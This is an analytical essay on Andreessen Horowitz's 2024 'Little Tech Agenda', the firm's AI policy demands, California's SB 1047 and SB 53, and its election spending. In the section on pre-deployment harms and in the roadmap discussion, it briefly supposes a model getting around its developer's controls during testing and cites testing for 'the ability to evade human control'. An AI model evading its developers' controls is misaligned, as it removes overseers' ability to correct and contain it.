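# Andreessen Horowitz's Little Tech Agenda and its demands for AI policy

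## What the 2024 manifesto argues

*The Little Tech Agenda* is a political manifesto that Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of the American venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), published on the firm's website on July 5, 2024. "Little Tech" is their term for technology startups, in contrast to the established companies of Big Tech. Their central claim is that bad government policy has become the biggest threat to startups, and they promise that the firm will back or oppose politicians on that issue alone. The manifesto contains very little about AI. The firm's detailed demands on AI policy are in other a16z documents, from before and after it.

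### The firm and its turn to politics

A venture capital firm uses money from outside investors, such as pension funds and university endowments, to buy shares in young companies. Many of these companies fail, and the firm earns its return from the few that succeed, when they list on a stock exchange or a larger company buys them. Andreessen and Horowitz founded their firm, Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), in 2009. Garfinkle (2026), in *Andreessen Horowitz’s shiny, new $15 billion*, calls it the "most-talked-about and controversial brand" in venture capital. In January 2026 it raised more than $15 billion across five new funds, its largest fundraising to date. a16z said this was more than 18% of all venture capital allocated in the US in 2025, according to Reuters' *Andreessen Horowitz raises $15 billion across five funds for tech startup investments* (2026). The new money took its total assets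 under management past $90 billion, according to Finviz's *Andreessen Horowitz Raises More Than $15 Billion*.

Much of this depends on AI and crypto. The January total included $1.7 billion for AI infrastructure, and the firm raised another $1.1 billion in August for a fund of the same kind, according to *Andreessen Horowitz raises $1.1B AI infrastructure fund for chips, robots and more* (Deutscher, 2026). Its crypto arm invests in digital currencies and other products that run on blockchains, which are shared ledgers that no single company controls. It has raised nearly $10 billion across five funds, according to The Information's *Andreessen Horowitz to Drop ‘Crypto’ From Name of Flagship Blockchain Fund*. The firm also owns shares in defence companies such as Anduril and Shield AI.

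The manifesto had a forerunner in *Politics and the Future*, where Horowitz (2023) announced on December 14, 2023, that the firm would support political candidates for the first time. He wrote that Big Tech already had plenty of representation in Washington but cared more about protecting its monopolies than about technological progress, so startups needed a voice of their own. He accepted some regulation, praising the internet rules of the 1990s and asking for clear crypto rules that would drive out bad actors, but he blamed "misguided and politicized" rules for killing nuclear power. On AI, Horowitz already distinguished between what a system does and how its developer builds it. He wanted the law to require that systems behave within society's rules "without regulating math, FLOPs, methods of R&D". (FLOPs are the arithmetic operations a computer performs, a common measure of the computing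 power used to train a model.)

### The argument step by step

The July 2024 manifesto begins with national power. Andreessen and Horowitz argue that the United States led the world in technology, the economy and military strength during the twentieth century. In their account, technology strengthens the economy and the military, economic growth pays for research and weapons, and military dominance protects both technology and the economy.

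"The Little Tech Agenda" then argues that startups lead in technology, with examples from Edison and Ford to SpaceX and Tesla. It grants that universities, government laboratories and corporate laboratories have all played key roles. A startup, it argues, has the advantage of a fresh start, but its established competitors have better-known brands, more customers, more money and often the government on their side.

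That last advantage is regulatory capture, the idea the rest of the argument depends on. Regulatory capture happens when established companies shape laws or agencies so that the rules protect them from competitors. It can happen without bribery, and even through rules that look fair. Suppose a new law requires every company in a market to keep a compliance department that costs $5 million a year. A company with $50 billion in revenue can easily afford that, but a company with ten employees can't enter the market. The large company may therefore benefit from lobbying for the law, even though it also has to pay for compliance.

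Andreessen and Horowitz describe capture as a stage in the life of a successful company. Dominant firms begin as startups, grow, and then "pull the rope ladder up behind them". Monopolies and cartels follow, then stagnation. Slow productivity growth means slow income growth, and when the economy barely grows, politics becomes a fight over who takes what from whom. Their remedy is to encourage new startups and stop big companies from turning the government against them. Startups have less of a presence in Washington than big companies, so someone has to defend them there.

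If today's startups are tomorrow's incumbents, lobbying for startups also helps future incumbents, and a rule that favours a startup now may protect a giant later. "The Little Tech Agenda" does not mention this consequence, and it sets no size or age at which a company stops being Little Tech.

### Six complaints, six proposals and three mentions of AI

Andreessen and Horowitz give six examples of government hostility to startups:

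- Agencies have used investigations, prosecutions and threats to hobble new industries such as blockchain.
- Agencies are now getting clearance to do the same to AI.
- Agencies are pressing banks to cut off startups and founders they dislike.
- Agencies are blocking big companies from buying startups.
- The federal government, as a buyer of defence and intelligence technology, favours big incumbents more than ever.
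- The government is proposing a tax on unrealised capital gains, meaning gains in the value of assets that the owner has not sold. A founder whose shares had risen on paper could owe tax without having received any cash.

Only the complaint about defence purchasing is a straightforward case of rules that favour incumbents. The tax has no obvious connection with regulatory capture, and the ban on acquisitions frustrates big buyers as much as startups. In its complaints about crypto, AI and banking, "The Little Tech Agenda" names no incumbent behind the pressure. It attributes the government's hostility to startups partly to "explicit decisions" and partly to "inertial drift", along with the absence of startups from Washington. That may well be right, but it is a different and weaker theory than the claim that companies capture their regulators.

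The six proposals are wider in scope. The Little Tech Agenda calls for regulatory reform in health care, education and housing to strip incumbents of their protection. It also calls for a return of American manufacturing based on automation and AI, and for new companies to rebuild the defence industry with autonomous and AI systems. The other three proposals are environmental reform to allow more nuclear power, more high-skilled immigration, and a government-wide programme to help US technology companies compete abroad against China and the European Union. None of the six comes with a bill or a budget. No proposal would restrain Big Tech, which is mentioned only in the opening definition, and a programme to promote US technology companies abroad would presumably help Google at least as much as a startup.

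The manifesto mentions AI three times, once as a grievance and twice as a hope. The grievance is a single sentence that names no agency, bill or rule. Andreessen and Horowitz do not propose regulating uses of AI rather than models, discuss whether developers should need a licence, or mention open-source AI. The manifesto is therefore the wrong source to cite for those positions, and even Horowitz's one sentence of December 2023 comes closer to them. The manifesto's complaint about blockchain is also hard to reconcile with regulating uses, since an agency that waits for harm and then enforces existing law has to use investigations and prosecutions.

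### Does slow productivity growth show regulatory capture?

The manifesto's main statistical claim is that productivity growth is lower after fifty years of computers and the internet than it was before the 1970s. This is correct as a comparison of long averages. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Average annual rate of change of productivity growth* gives a growth rate of 2.8% a year from 1947 to 1973 for output per hour in American business outside farming. The Bureau's *Productivity and Costs* (2026) gives a rate of 1.5% for the business cycle from late 2007 to late 2019, and 2.2% from late 2019 to the third quarter of 2026. The 2.8% figure dates from 2009 and the Bureau has since revised its series, but the gap is large.

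The years between those two endpoints fit the argument less well. Older Bureau of Labor Statistics figures show that growth fell sharply after 1973 and stayed at or below 1.5% a year until 1995. As the internet spread, growth recovered to 2.5% in the late 1990s and 3.0% in the first half of the 2000s, which was above the post-war rate, before dropping back to 1.7% between 2005 and 2008. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (2009) noted that observers often credit the recovery to capital investment and better technology. Steadily tightening capture would not by itself explain why growth recovered after 1995 and slowed again ten years later.

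Recent productivity growth also fits poorly with Andreessen and Horowitz's claim that government was "now far more hostile" to startups than before. Some weeks before the manifesto came out, the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2024) reported that productivity had grown at annualised rates of 3.3%, 4.6% and 3.5% in the last three quarters of 2023. Growth fell to 0.3% in the next quarter, but the revised figure for 2024 as a whole is 3.2%, higher than the average for 1947 to 1973. Quarterly and even yearly figures fluctuate, so they are weak evidence. But The Productivity Institute's *Q1 2026* also puts the current trend at 2.5%, up from below 2% between 2009 and 2019, though it adds that no recent period has matched the two decades after the Second World War.

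"The Little Tech Agenda" offers no evidence that regulatory capture caused the slowdown beyond high prices and stagnant quality in health care, education and housing, which it calls "sure signs" of capture. Capture probably does play some part in those industries, but there are other explanations. A teacher can't teach many more pupils per hour than in 1970, but schools have to match the wages that more productive industries pay, so the price of schooling rises even without capture. In housing, the rules that limit building often protect existing homeowners rather than a dominant company.

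Economists disagree about what caused the slowdown. Sprague (2021), in a Bureau of Labor Statistics study of the years since 2005, estimated the cumulative loss of output at $10.9 trillion and wrote that many observers were still wondering why it had happened. The World Economic Forum's *Here's what US productivity growth looked like before and during the pandemic* (2022) reports research attributing the weak 2010s to companies that panicked in the Great Recession and laid off too many workers. Andreessen and Horowitz treat productivity growth as the rate of technological improvement, but the Bureau of Labor Statistics lists technology as one of many influences on output per hour, along with capital investment, managerial skill and how fully businesses use their capacity.

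National averages can't confirm or refute the claim about capture. Growth might have been even faster without capture, and the damage might take decades to appear. A better test would compare industries where incumbents shaped the rules with similar industries where they didn't.

### Selling startups to the incumbents

The complaint about blocked acquisitions is the hardest to reconcile with the rest of the manifesto. Andreessen and Horowitz describe incumbents as "out to strangle startup competition in the cradle", but they also object when regulators stop incumbents from buying startups.

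Investors can reasonably reply that few startups reach the stock market, so a sale to a larger company is often the only way for founders, employees and investors to get their money out. Much of that money can go into new startups. The prospect of a sale also makes people more willing to fund a risky company, so a government that blocks sales may end up with fewer startups.

An acquisition's effect on competition depends on the startup. If the startup makes something that complements the buyer's products, or would otherwise have closed, the sale does little harm to competition and frees money for the next attempt. If it might have grown into a rival, the sale removes the competitive pressure that, according to the manifesto, keeps incumbents "vital and dynamic". This theory seems to call for a merger policy that distinguishes between these cases, but the manifesto does not propose one. It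 also cites no blocked deal that would let readers judge whether regulators were blocking the wrong sales.

### Whose agenda is it?

Six days after the manifesto appeared, Dave Karpf, who studies digital politics at George Washington University, published a scathing reply, *The “Little Tech Agenda” is Just Self-Serving Nonsense* (2024). He argues that a16z's positions follow from what it owns. In his view, the firm wants the crypto industry to regulate itself because it holds crypto companies, and it wants government to leave AI alone because it holds AI startups. It is happy to sell those startups to Big Tech and to have the government as a customer, and it opposes taxes on venture capital. Karpf also asks why decades of slow productivity growth became a problem only once venture capitalists began to worry about their portfolios. He had remarked in *Parsing the Political Project of Techno-Optimism*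 (2023), a piece on another of Andreessen's manifestos, that Andreessen and his colleagues are too rich to need arguments that persuade on the merits.

The complaints closely match the firm's holdings, and Andreessen and Horowitz say openly that the tax would kill the venture capital industry as well as startups. They can still be right despite their financial interest, and Karpf overreaches in places. He writes that the agenda's backers oppose a Federal Trade Commission that prevents outright fraud, but the manifesto contains no such demand, and Horowitz had asked in 2023 for rules against bad actors in crypto. Cases where the interests of startups and their investors might diverge are more telling. Acquisitions are one such case, and Andreessen and Horowitz take the investors' side on them without mentioning the conflict.

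Andreessen's other positions make it even harder to separate Little Tech from the incumbents. He has sat on the board of Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, since June 2008, according to Meta's *Leadership and Governance*, which also lists him as a director of the crypto exchange Coinbase. Meta's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026) records that shareholders re-elected him on May 27, 2026, with about 96% of the votes, for a term that lasts until the next annual meeting. A director has a legal duty to serve the company's interests, so Andreessen, who co-wrote the case against incumbents, must serve the interests of one of the largest. This doesn't show that he wrote the manifesto for Meta's benefit, but it does mean that the firm is poorly placed to present itself as an outsider.

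The claim that startups lack a presence in Washington is also dated. *Marc Andreessen joins the Pentagon's board, and the old line blurs* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that by June 2026 Andreessen had a seat on the Defense Policy Board, which advises the Pentagon, while his firm had billions of dollars at stake in decisions that the board helps to shape. His financial disclosure is not public. Any well-organised interest with access to officials can capture regulators, and that can include a large investor in startups. In August 2026, *Andreessen Horowitz DOJ probe* (Stan, 2026) reported that the Justice Department was investigating, under a 1914 law, whether the firm's partners sit on the boards of competing AI companies. An investigation is not a finding of wrongdoing, but this one concerns whether a common investor might weaken competition among startups themselves.

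A defender of the firm can answer that venture capitalists may have to wait many years for a young company to grow before they can sell their shares at a profit. They therefore need markets that last, and have reason to fear a scandal or public backlash that would destroy an industry before its companies mature. This fairly answers the charge that the firm only wants quick profits from lax rules. It answers Karpf's main point less well, because a market can last for twenty years and make its investors rich while some of the harm it does falls on people outside it, and that harm doesn't appear in a fund's returns.

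## The AI demands: regulate uses, require no licences, protect open source

a16z makes three main demands of AI lawmakers. They should regulate what people do with AI and leave its development alone, they should not make anyone obtain a licence to train or release a model, and they should protect open-source models. (In this debate, an open-source model is one whose weights, the numerical parameters it learned in training, anyone may download, run and modify.) All three come from documents other than the manifesto, and the later ones accept more regulation than the demands suggest.

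### Where each demand comes from

The demand about open source is the oldest. Andreessen made it in "Why AI Will Save the World", an essay published on June 6, 2023 (Guzman, 2023, *Marc Andreessen, the VC who famously said software will ‘eat the world’*). According to The Decoder's *Will AI save the world?*, he wanted AI companies of every size to build aggressively without government interference, and open-source AI to spread without barriers. He also warned that big companies would exaggerate AI risks to win protection from competitors.

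The rule about uses took longer to develop. Horowitz had sketched it in one sentence in December 2023, and it reappeared on November 1, 2024, in *AI for Startups*, a joint statement with Microsoft. Horowitz, Smith and colleagues (2024) asked for regulation that focuses on "the application and misuse of technology" and whose benefits outweigh its costs, including the cost of bureaucracy to startups. They also wanted protection for open source and a "right to learn", meaning that copyright law should not stop developers from training models on published works. Microsoft is a clear example of an incumbent, yet its chief executive and its president both signed this list of demands on behalf of startups. The statement also credits the manifesto with policy ideas for promoting AI innovation, though the manifesto contains little about AI.

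On January 27, 2025, Matt Perault, a16z's head of AI policy, turned the idea into a slogan in *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development* (Perault, 2025). In March, *a16z's Recommendations for the National AI Action Plan* (Ramaswamy, McCune and Perault, 2025) repeated it to the White House and added that the federal government should lead in regulating the market for models. The fullest version is a16z's *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation*, a nine-point plan dated December 17, 2025.

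### A hiring tool that discriminates

Perault compares AI to a hammer. The law punishes people who hurt others with a hammer, but lawmakers don't create a separate legal regime for making hammers. An example from hiring shows how this approach would work for AI and where it has problems.

Suppose a startup trains a program on a retailer's past hiring decisions, and the retailer uses it to choose whom to interview. The program selects 30% of the men who apply but only 15% of equally qualified women. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 already bans sex discrimination in employment. An employer can break it without intending to, unless it can show that its selection method is related to the job and necessary for the business. So a rejected applicant can sue the retailer, which can't excuse itself by blaming the software. The retailer may then try to recover any damages it pays from the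 startup under their contract. The startup's liability to the applicants is less certain, because it wasn't the employer.

a16z's roadmap endorses this result. It also asks Congress to give enforcement agencies the budget, staff and technical expertise to bring such cases.

A development-based rule would make the startup test the program for such gaps before selling it, write an impact assessment, or pay for an outside audit. Someone might then notice the gap between 30 and 15 before any woman loses an interview. A rejected applicant can't easily notice it herself, because she sees only her own rejection and may not even know that a program made the decision. But every developer would have to do the paperwork, including those whose programs are fair, and an assessment can still miss the bias.

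Perault argues against impact assessments in *The Little Tech Agenda for AI*, a September 2025 a16z podcast with Collin McCune, the firm's head of government affairs. His example is a Colorado law that requires companies to decide whether their use of AI is high-risk and, if it is, usually to carry out an assessment. Many of a16z's startups have no general counsel to make that decision. He prefers an alternative Colorado legislators considered, which would simply have stated that using AI to violate the state's anti-discrimination law is illegal.

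But Perault also says that existing law has no exceptions for AI. If he is right, the alternative would mostly ban what is already illegal. It would not help the applicant find out what happened to her, though more money for enforcement probably would.

Colorado's law also classifies AI by its use, so the difference between use and development can't be a16z's whole reason for opposing it. a16z objects to a duty that applies before any harm has occurred. The slogan conflates what the law should regulate with when it should act.

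### Licences, and what a16z counts as one

A licensing regime would require developers to get government permission before training or releasing a model. On May 16, 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked a Senate subcommittee for an agency that would license the most powerful AI systems and could revoke those licences, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *ChatGPT CEO to Congress* (2023). The law firm Pillsbury noted that senators from both parties, including Democrat Richard Durbin and Republican Lindsey Graham, supported a federal AI agency at the hearing. Some speakers also wanted an international body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency.

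Andreessen's essay came out three weeks later. In a passage quoted by SiliconANGLE (2023), he divides people who call for regulation into "Baptists", who sincerely fear the technology, and "Bootleggers", who expect to profit from the rules. The names come from American alcohol bans, which both preachers and smugglers welcomed. He thinks the Bootleggers usually win and get a cartel.

The competition argument against licences is good. An established company can earn money from its existing products while it waits for permission, and it has the staff to help write the licensing test. A startup spends its investors' money the whole time it waits. McCune's comparison with nuclear power is weaker. He argues in the podcast that nuclear regulation left the United States with two or three new plants in fifty years, and that the same approach to AI would mean losing to China. But construction costs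 and competition from cheaper fuels also held nuclear power back, and governments license reactors because an accident can hurt people who never agreed to the risk.

In September 2025 Perault said that few people still wanted a licensing regime. The firm has since used the term more broadly. In a16z's *Catching Up on the Current Moment in AI Policy*, a conversation from spring 2026, Perault says that a mandatory federal test with a minimum score for release sounds to him like licensing. That is fair, since a developer whose model fails can't release it. He also applies the word to a voluntary scheme that gives developers some protection from lawsuits if they pass a certification, though he admits it is "probably not exactly the right term". He worries that big companies would find certification easier and gain an advantage in court. They might, but almost any safety measure that costs money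 could favour big companies. He is more open to a range of affordable benchmarks that startups could use to test their models.

### Why open source matters to the firm

A startup that can download a capable model does not have to pay to train one. It can fine-tune the model (train it further on a smaller set of data) and sell a product for lawyers or doctors. Horowitz and colleagues add that open models let outsiders look for security flaws. Open models also give a startup an alternative to renting a model from a company that may compete with it.

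The second argument responds to an early worry that American open models would hand the technology to China. Ramaswamy and colleagues cite DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model, as a sign that other countries can catch up if American policy neglects competitiveness. If China has strong models anyway, restricting American ones achieves less. Some releases can still be harmful, because criminals can use open models too.

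The third argument is about liability. Once a developer has published a model's weights, it can't see or control what others do with them. Fortune (2024) reported that opponents of California's 2024 AI safety bill thought it left developers afraid of being liable for how customers used or modified their models. A developer who fears this may not publish its model, and the startups that depend on the model would lose it.

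Open source is also the hardest case for use-based regulation. Someone can strip the safeguards out of a downloaded model, and its developer has no way to recall it. If the person who then misuses the model is anonymous or abroad, the law can't easily punish them, and a16z does not want the law to hold the developer responsible.

### SB 1047 as a test of the startup argument

California's Senate Bill 1047 is the best test of a16z's claim that rules on AI development crush startups. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced it in February 2024. The final text, reproduced in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), covered a model only if its training used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. Before training, the developer had to write a safety protocol and be able to shut the model down. Before release,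 it had to assess whether the model could cause "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on infrastructure. From 2026, it also had to hire an outside auditor every year.

Wiener (2024), in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, argued that the bill therefore covered "only large labs, not startups". He wrote that it required no licence and that the large labs had already promised to do such testing voluntarily. He added that people harmed by a model could sue its developer under existing law, whatever the model had cost.

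a16z (2024) replied on August 2 in a 14-page letter, which addressed an earlier version of the bill. The firm had investments in nearly 100 AI developers at the time. It wrote that AI startups routinely spend more than $100 million on training, and cited several of its own companies that had raised well over that sum. But the bill counted the cost of training a single model, and a company can raise $100 million without spending it all on one model.

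The letter also warned that progress would soon bring many startups under the bill. It compared the threshold to 1990s export controls on "supercomputers" that would now apply to smartphones. This would be a strong objection to a threshold based on computing power alone, but SB 1047 also had a cost threshold. Together, the two imply a price of $1 per 10^18 operations. If that price halved, a training run of 10^26 operations would cost $50 million and the bill would no longer cover it. Starting in 2027, the state agency in charge could change the computing threshold but not the dollar amounts, according to the *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*. In an interview that a16z published, Anjney Midha said the $100 million figure had the same basic flaws as the computing threshold. His criticism was fair if startups' training budgets kept growing, though a company that spends $100 million on one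 model can probably afford a compliance team.

The a16z letter wrongly lists three existing models as exceeding the bill's fine-tuning threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations. The firm counted all the computing power behind each model, but the threshold applied only to the computing power used to fine-tune a model the bill already covered. Wiener had written a month earlier that no publicly released model had reached 10^26 operations.

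The legislature met several of the letter's other objections. An analysis by the California State Assembly shows that an earlier version used computing power alone to decide which fine-tuned models it covered, and the final text added a minimum cost of $10 million. a16z had objected that executives would have to describe uncertain risks under penalty of perjury, and the legislature removed the perjury clause. Apart from the requirement to stop training, the shutdown duty in the final text applied only to models that the developer controls. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Guide to SB 1047*, called the bill "by far the best light-touch bill we are ever going to get".

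The direct version of the startup argument therefore fails for nearly all startups, but an indirect version remains plausible. The developer of a covered model would have had to take reasonable care that modified copies would not cause critical harm, which could have made a company like Meta more reluctant to publish its weights. A startup fine-tuning such a model for $1 million would have had no duties under the bill, but the model might not have been available to it. How large this effect would have been is unknown.

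SB 1047, which Elon Musk supported and the Democratic congresswoman Nancy Pelosi criticised, passed the Assembly by 49 votes to 15, according to JURIST's *California governor vetoes AI regulation bill for over-breadth* (2024). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he partly agreed with a16z, objecting that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. But he and the firm had opposite complaints about the thresholds. He thought the bill exempted smaller models that might prove just as dangerous. He also wrote that California "cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe" before acting.

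Exactly a year later he signed a successor, SB 53. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations but drops the training-cost threshold. Its heavier duties, such as publishing and following a safety framework, apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A startup with less revenue is therefore exempt from most of them, even if it trains a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time).

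### What the roadmap accepts

a16z's roadmap came less than three months after SB 53. Four of its nine points are about public investment: worker training, shared computing and data, research, and AI in government services. The other five concern regulation. One is the familiar demand to punish harmful uses, and the rest accept rules that the slogan would not lead a reader to expect.

The roadmap suggests that developers of powerful base models disclose a short list of "AI model facts":

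- who built the model
- when it came out and what period its training data covers
- its intended uses, and the kinds of input and output it supports
- the languages it supports
- its terms of service or licence

SB 53 requires a very similar list from everyone who releases a frontier model. The two sides disagree about the safety information that SB 53 demands from large developers. McCune said in the spring 2026 conversation that such frameworks favour companies with the most lawyers. This is hard to reconcile with the $500 million revenue threshold, which exempts smaller companies from those demands. Perault gave a better reply in the 2025 podcast. He said rules for three or five companies don't reassure a16z because it wants many more companies at the frontier.

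On national security, the roadmap suggests a federal office to test models for dangerous capabilities, including help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks and "the ability to evade human control". Andreessen (2023), by contrast, had described AI as something that people own and control "like any other technology", and dismissed killer robots as something from the movies.

The child protections are the most detailed part. Children under 13 would need a parent's consent to use AI services. If a company knows a user is between 13 and 17, it would have to give parents controls over privacy, content and hours of use, and tell the user that the system is not a human or a licensed therapist. Companies would also need procedures for users who talk about suicide. The roadmap opposes a general ban on AI for minors.

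Finally, a16z wants Congress to regulate model development, because models cross state lines, and states to police harmful uses within their borders. States could enforce their own consumer protection, civil rights and child safety laws, and their courts would still hear injury claims. The Daily Upside's *Child Protection, National Security Lead Proposed AI Laws from Andreesen Horowitz* noted that this broke with the idea of exclusive national oversight, a week after President Trump ordered pressure on states to drop their own AI rules. But states would lose the power to regulate development, and a16z advises Congress to use that power very little. The firm's campaign to override state AI laws depends on this division of powers.

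The disclosure list regulates development, since it binds developers whether or not anyone misuses the model. Parental controls and suicide procedures are closer to regulating use because they concern the finished product, but they also apply before any harm occurs. Federal testing would fit the slogan only if the results had no consequences. a16z's actual position seems to be easier to defend than the slogan: the government may ask for information and set some rules for consumer products, as long as it doesn't delay a model's release or impose costs that a startup can't bear.

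### When punishment comes too late

Use-based regulation relies on the threat of punishment, and some harms are too large for that to work. A startup with $50 million in assets can pay at most $50 million, whether it has caused $50 million of damage or $5 billion. In its letter on SB 1047, a16z points out that federal law already bans biological weapons and large cyberattacks, but the threat of prison does not deter a terrorist who expects to die.

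Other harms can arise before anyone outside the company uses the model, when there is no customer to prosecute. A thief might steal the weights during training, or a model might get around its developer's controls while employees are testing it. SB 53 addresses such harms by requiring large developers to assess the risks from their own internal use of frontier models.

In the 2025 podcast, Perault says that the legal system is designed to act after the fact, and compares prevention to watching people and arresting them for crimes they might commit. The comparison doesn't work well, because a model has no right to be left alone and governments routinely check medicines and aircraft before anyone is hurt.

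Perault's other reply is about marginal risk, the danger that a model adds to what people could already do without it. He credits the idea to Martin Casado, a partner at a16z. If a chatbot repeats instructions that anyone can find in a library, restricting the chatbot prevents very little. He therefore argues that new rules should wait for evidence of added danger. He accepts that such evidence might appear, and says existing law is "probably not where we end".

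This is a sensible standard, but it doesn't settle the argument in a16z's favour. SB 1047 and SB 53 already included a version of it, since both exclude harm from information that is publicly available elsewhere. The roadmap also applies the standard badly to cyberattacks. Just after warning that AI could let many more people carry out sophisticated attacks, it says that AI adds no new risk there because it helps attackers and defenders alike. But AI can help both sides and still give attackers an advantage, especially when a hospital or a water company is slow to adopt new defences.

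Measuring marginal risk also requires testing a model before release, which is presumably why the roadmap calls for a federal office to do it. The roadmap does not specify what should happen if the office finds that a new model gives real help to someone building a biological weapon. Under a16z's view of licensing, the government could not make release depend on the result, but it could publish the finding and ask the developer to wait.

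## The claim of political neutrality and the election spending

In the manifesto, Andreessen and Horowitz say their firm supports politicians who support Little Tech, opposes those who oppose it, and works "in good faith" with anyone in between. The firm promises to do this "regardless of party and regardless of their positions on other issues". Horowitz had already said in December 2023, "We are non-partisan, one issue voters".

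Claiming to be a single-issue donor is different from claiming to be non-partisan, because a donor can apply one test to every politician and still favour one party. An anti-abortion group in the United States, for example, can apply its test honestly and still give nearly all its money to Republicans. So a lean towards one party wouldn't by itself show that the founders broke their word. It would be stronger evidence if they punished one party's politicians for positions they excused in the other's, or if they funded a party as a whole, since each party contains both supporters and opponents of Little Tech.

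The promise also covers only the founders' political efforts "as a firm". Read literally, it does not limit how they spend their own money, and much of the money described below came from the two men in their own names.

### The Trump endorsement

On July 16, eleven days after the manifesto, Horowitz and Andreessen (2024) compared the candidates' technology policies on their podcast, in *Trump Vs. Biden*, and both endorsed Donald Trump. Hetzner (2024), in *Andreessen Horowitz founders endorse Trump*, quotes Horowitz as saying, "For Little Tech, we think Donald Trump is actually the right choice."

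This was a change of party for Andreessen, who had supported Democrats from Bill Clinton in 1996 to Hillary Clinton in 2016, according to The Free Press. The change began before the manifesto came out, as he had already spoken at a Trump fundraiser in June (Fortune, 2024). A single-issue donor may do that, but readers of the manifesto couldn't have known that he had probably already used its test to choose a candidate.

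The founders gave three main reasons. Andreessen called the proposed tax on unrealised gains "the final straw". The Biden administration wanted people worth more than $100 million to pay at least 25% a year on their income, including these gains. A founder who owns 40% of a startup that investors value at $500 million has $200 million on paper but perhaps very little cash. A 25% tax on that gain would cost her $50 million, so she would have to sell a quarter of her stake, if she could find a buyer. Andreessen concluded that people would go to work for Google instead of starting companies.

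He was describing the worst case. The Treasury's proposal let people whose wealth was mostly in assets that don't trade on a market exclude those assets from the yearly calculation and pay an extra charge when they sold them. The proposal also had little chance of passing a divided Congress.

The second reason was Biden's executive order on AI, signed on October 30, 2023. Anyone training a model with more than 10^26 operations, the threshold that SB 1047 later adopted, had to report the training run and safety test results to the federal government. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report the clusters. The order did not require a licence to train or release a model, but Andreessen warned of "an OPEC of AI", meaning a cartel of a few approved companies. He also said that White House officials had told the two founders that the government could classify whole areas of mathematics,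 as it had done with nuclear physics. That claim rests on the founders' own account of the meeting, and the order did not classify any mathematics. Their fear about where the order might lead is reasonable but hard to test.

The third reason was crypto. The founders accused the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, of going outside the law to crush the industry case by case. They also objected to Biden's veto of a measure, backed by some Senate Democrats, that would have made it easier for banks to hold crypto for clients. Hetzner points out that they did not mention why regulators had become stricter, particularly the collapse of the crypto exchange FTX and the fraud it exposed.

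All three reasons concern policies that affect startups and their investors, so the endorsement fits the single-issue promise reasonably well, even if those policies also bear on the firm's own holdings. It fits less well with the manifesto's full list of six proposals, all of which a single-issue voter would need to weigh. One was high-skilled immigration, which Trump's first administration had restricted, but it was not among the founders' main reasons.

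By October 2024, Andreessen and Horowitz had each given $2.5 million to a pro-Trump super PAC, and Andreessen had given another $844,600, the legal maximum, to Trump's campaign and the Republican Party, according to Bloomberg Law's *Silicon Valley’s Andreessen, Horowitz Give Millions to Trump* (2024). A super PAC is a committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates or coordinate its spending with them. The Free Press reports that Andreessen gave at least $4.5 million to such groups.

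On October 4, Horowitz told employees that he and his wife Felicia would also make a "significant donation" to groups supporting Kamala Harris, who had replaced Biden as the Democratic candidate. Axios' *Scoop* (2024) published his letter. He cited their friendship with Harris, whom they had known for more than ten years. He wrote that the firm would not update its position because Harris had not yet stated a technology policy. He did not give an amount for the donation. LittleSis, a database of political and business connections, lists a $2.5 million gift from Horowitz to Black PAC but doesn't connect it with Harris.

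The letter supports the neutrality claim more than it may seem to. Horowitz liked Harris, had spoken with her several times and was hopeful about her, but he still made the firm's position depend on a policy she had not announced. He demanded less of Trump, whose platform covered AI in two sentences, promising to repeal Biden's order and to support AI development "rooted in free speech and human flourishing".

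### From Fairshake to Leading the Future

The firm has pursued its political goals mainly through super PACs, first for crypto and then for AI. Its crypto super PAC, Fairshake, gets most of its money from a16z and the crypto companies Coinbase and Ripple. Fairshake has one arm for conservatives and one for progressives, though its spending has leaned towards Republicans, according to Citation Needed, Molly White's publication on technology and its political money.

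Fairshake spends heavily against a few opponents, which warns others, and spends smaller amounts supporting allies in both parties. In the 2024 primaries it spent $10 million against Katie Porter and $2 million against Jamaal Bowman, both Democrats, as Karpf noted in his reply to the manifesto. It also bought $12 million of ads for the Republican challenging Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio. The Democratic donor Ron Conway was so angry about this that he broke with the group, according to Moore (2025) in *AI Industry Picks up Crypto’s Big Money Playbook*. Brown lost, and Fairshake took credit for his defeat.

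In August 2025 a16z and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, launched Leading the Future to do the same for AI. Fortune (2025) reported a budget of $100 million and a plan to back both Democrats and Republicans. Its two leaders are Zac Moffatt, who runs a Republican digital agency, and Josh Vlasto, who once worked for the Democratic senator Chuck Schumer and has been a Fairshake spokesman since 2023. The network's main aim is a single federal framework that would override stronger state AI laws. Here too a16z is campaigning alongside an incumbent, since OpenAI is not part of Little Tech.

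Andreessen and Horowitz each gave $12.5 million in August 2025 and another $12.5 million in February 2026, according to Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, which draws on Federal Election Commission (FEC) filings. Their $50 million is about 60% of the $80.8 million that the network's super PACs reported raising. Brockman and his wife Anna gave $25 million. The full budget is unknown because an affiliated nonprofit, Build American AI, doesn't have to disclose its donors. Leading the Future said it and its affiliates raised $125 million in the second half of 2025, according to NOTUS, but the super PACs' FEC filings show only $50.8 million, according to Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry’s $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026).

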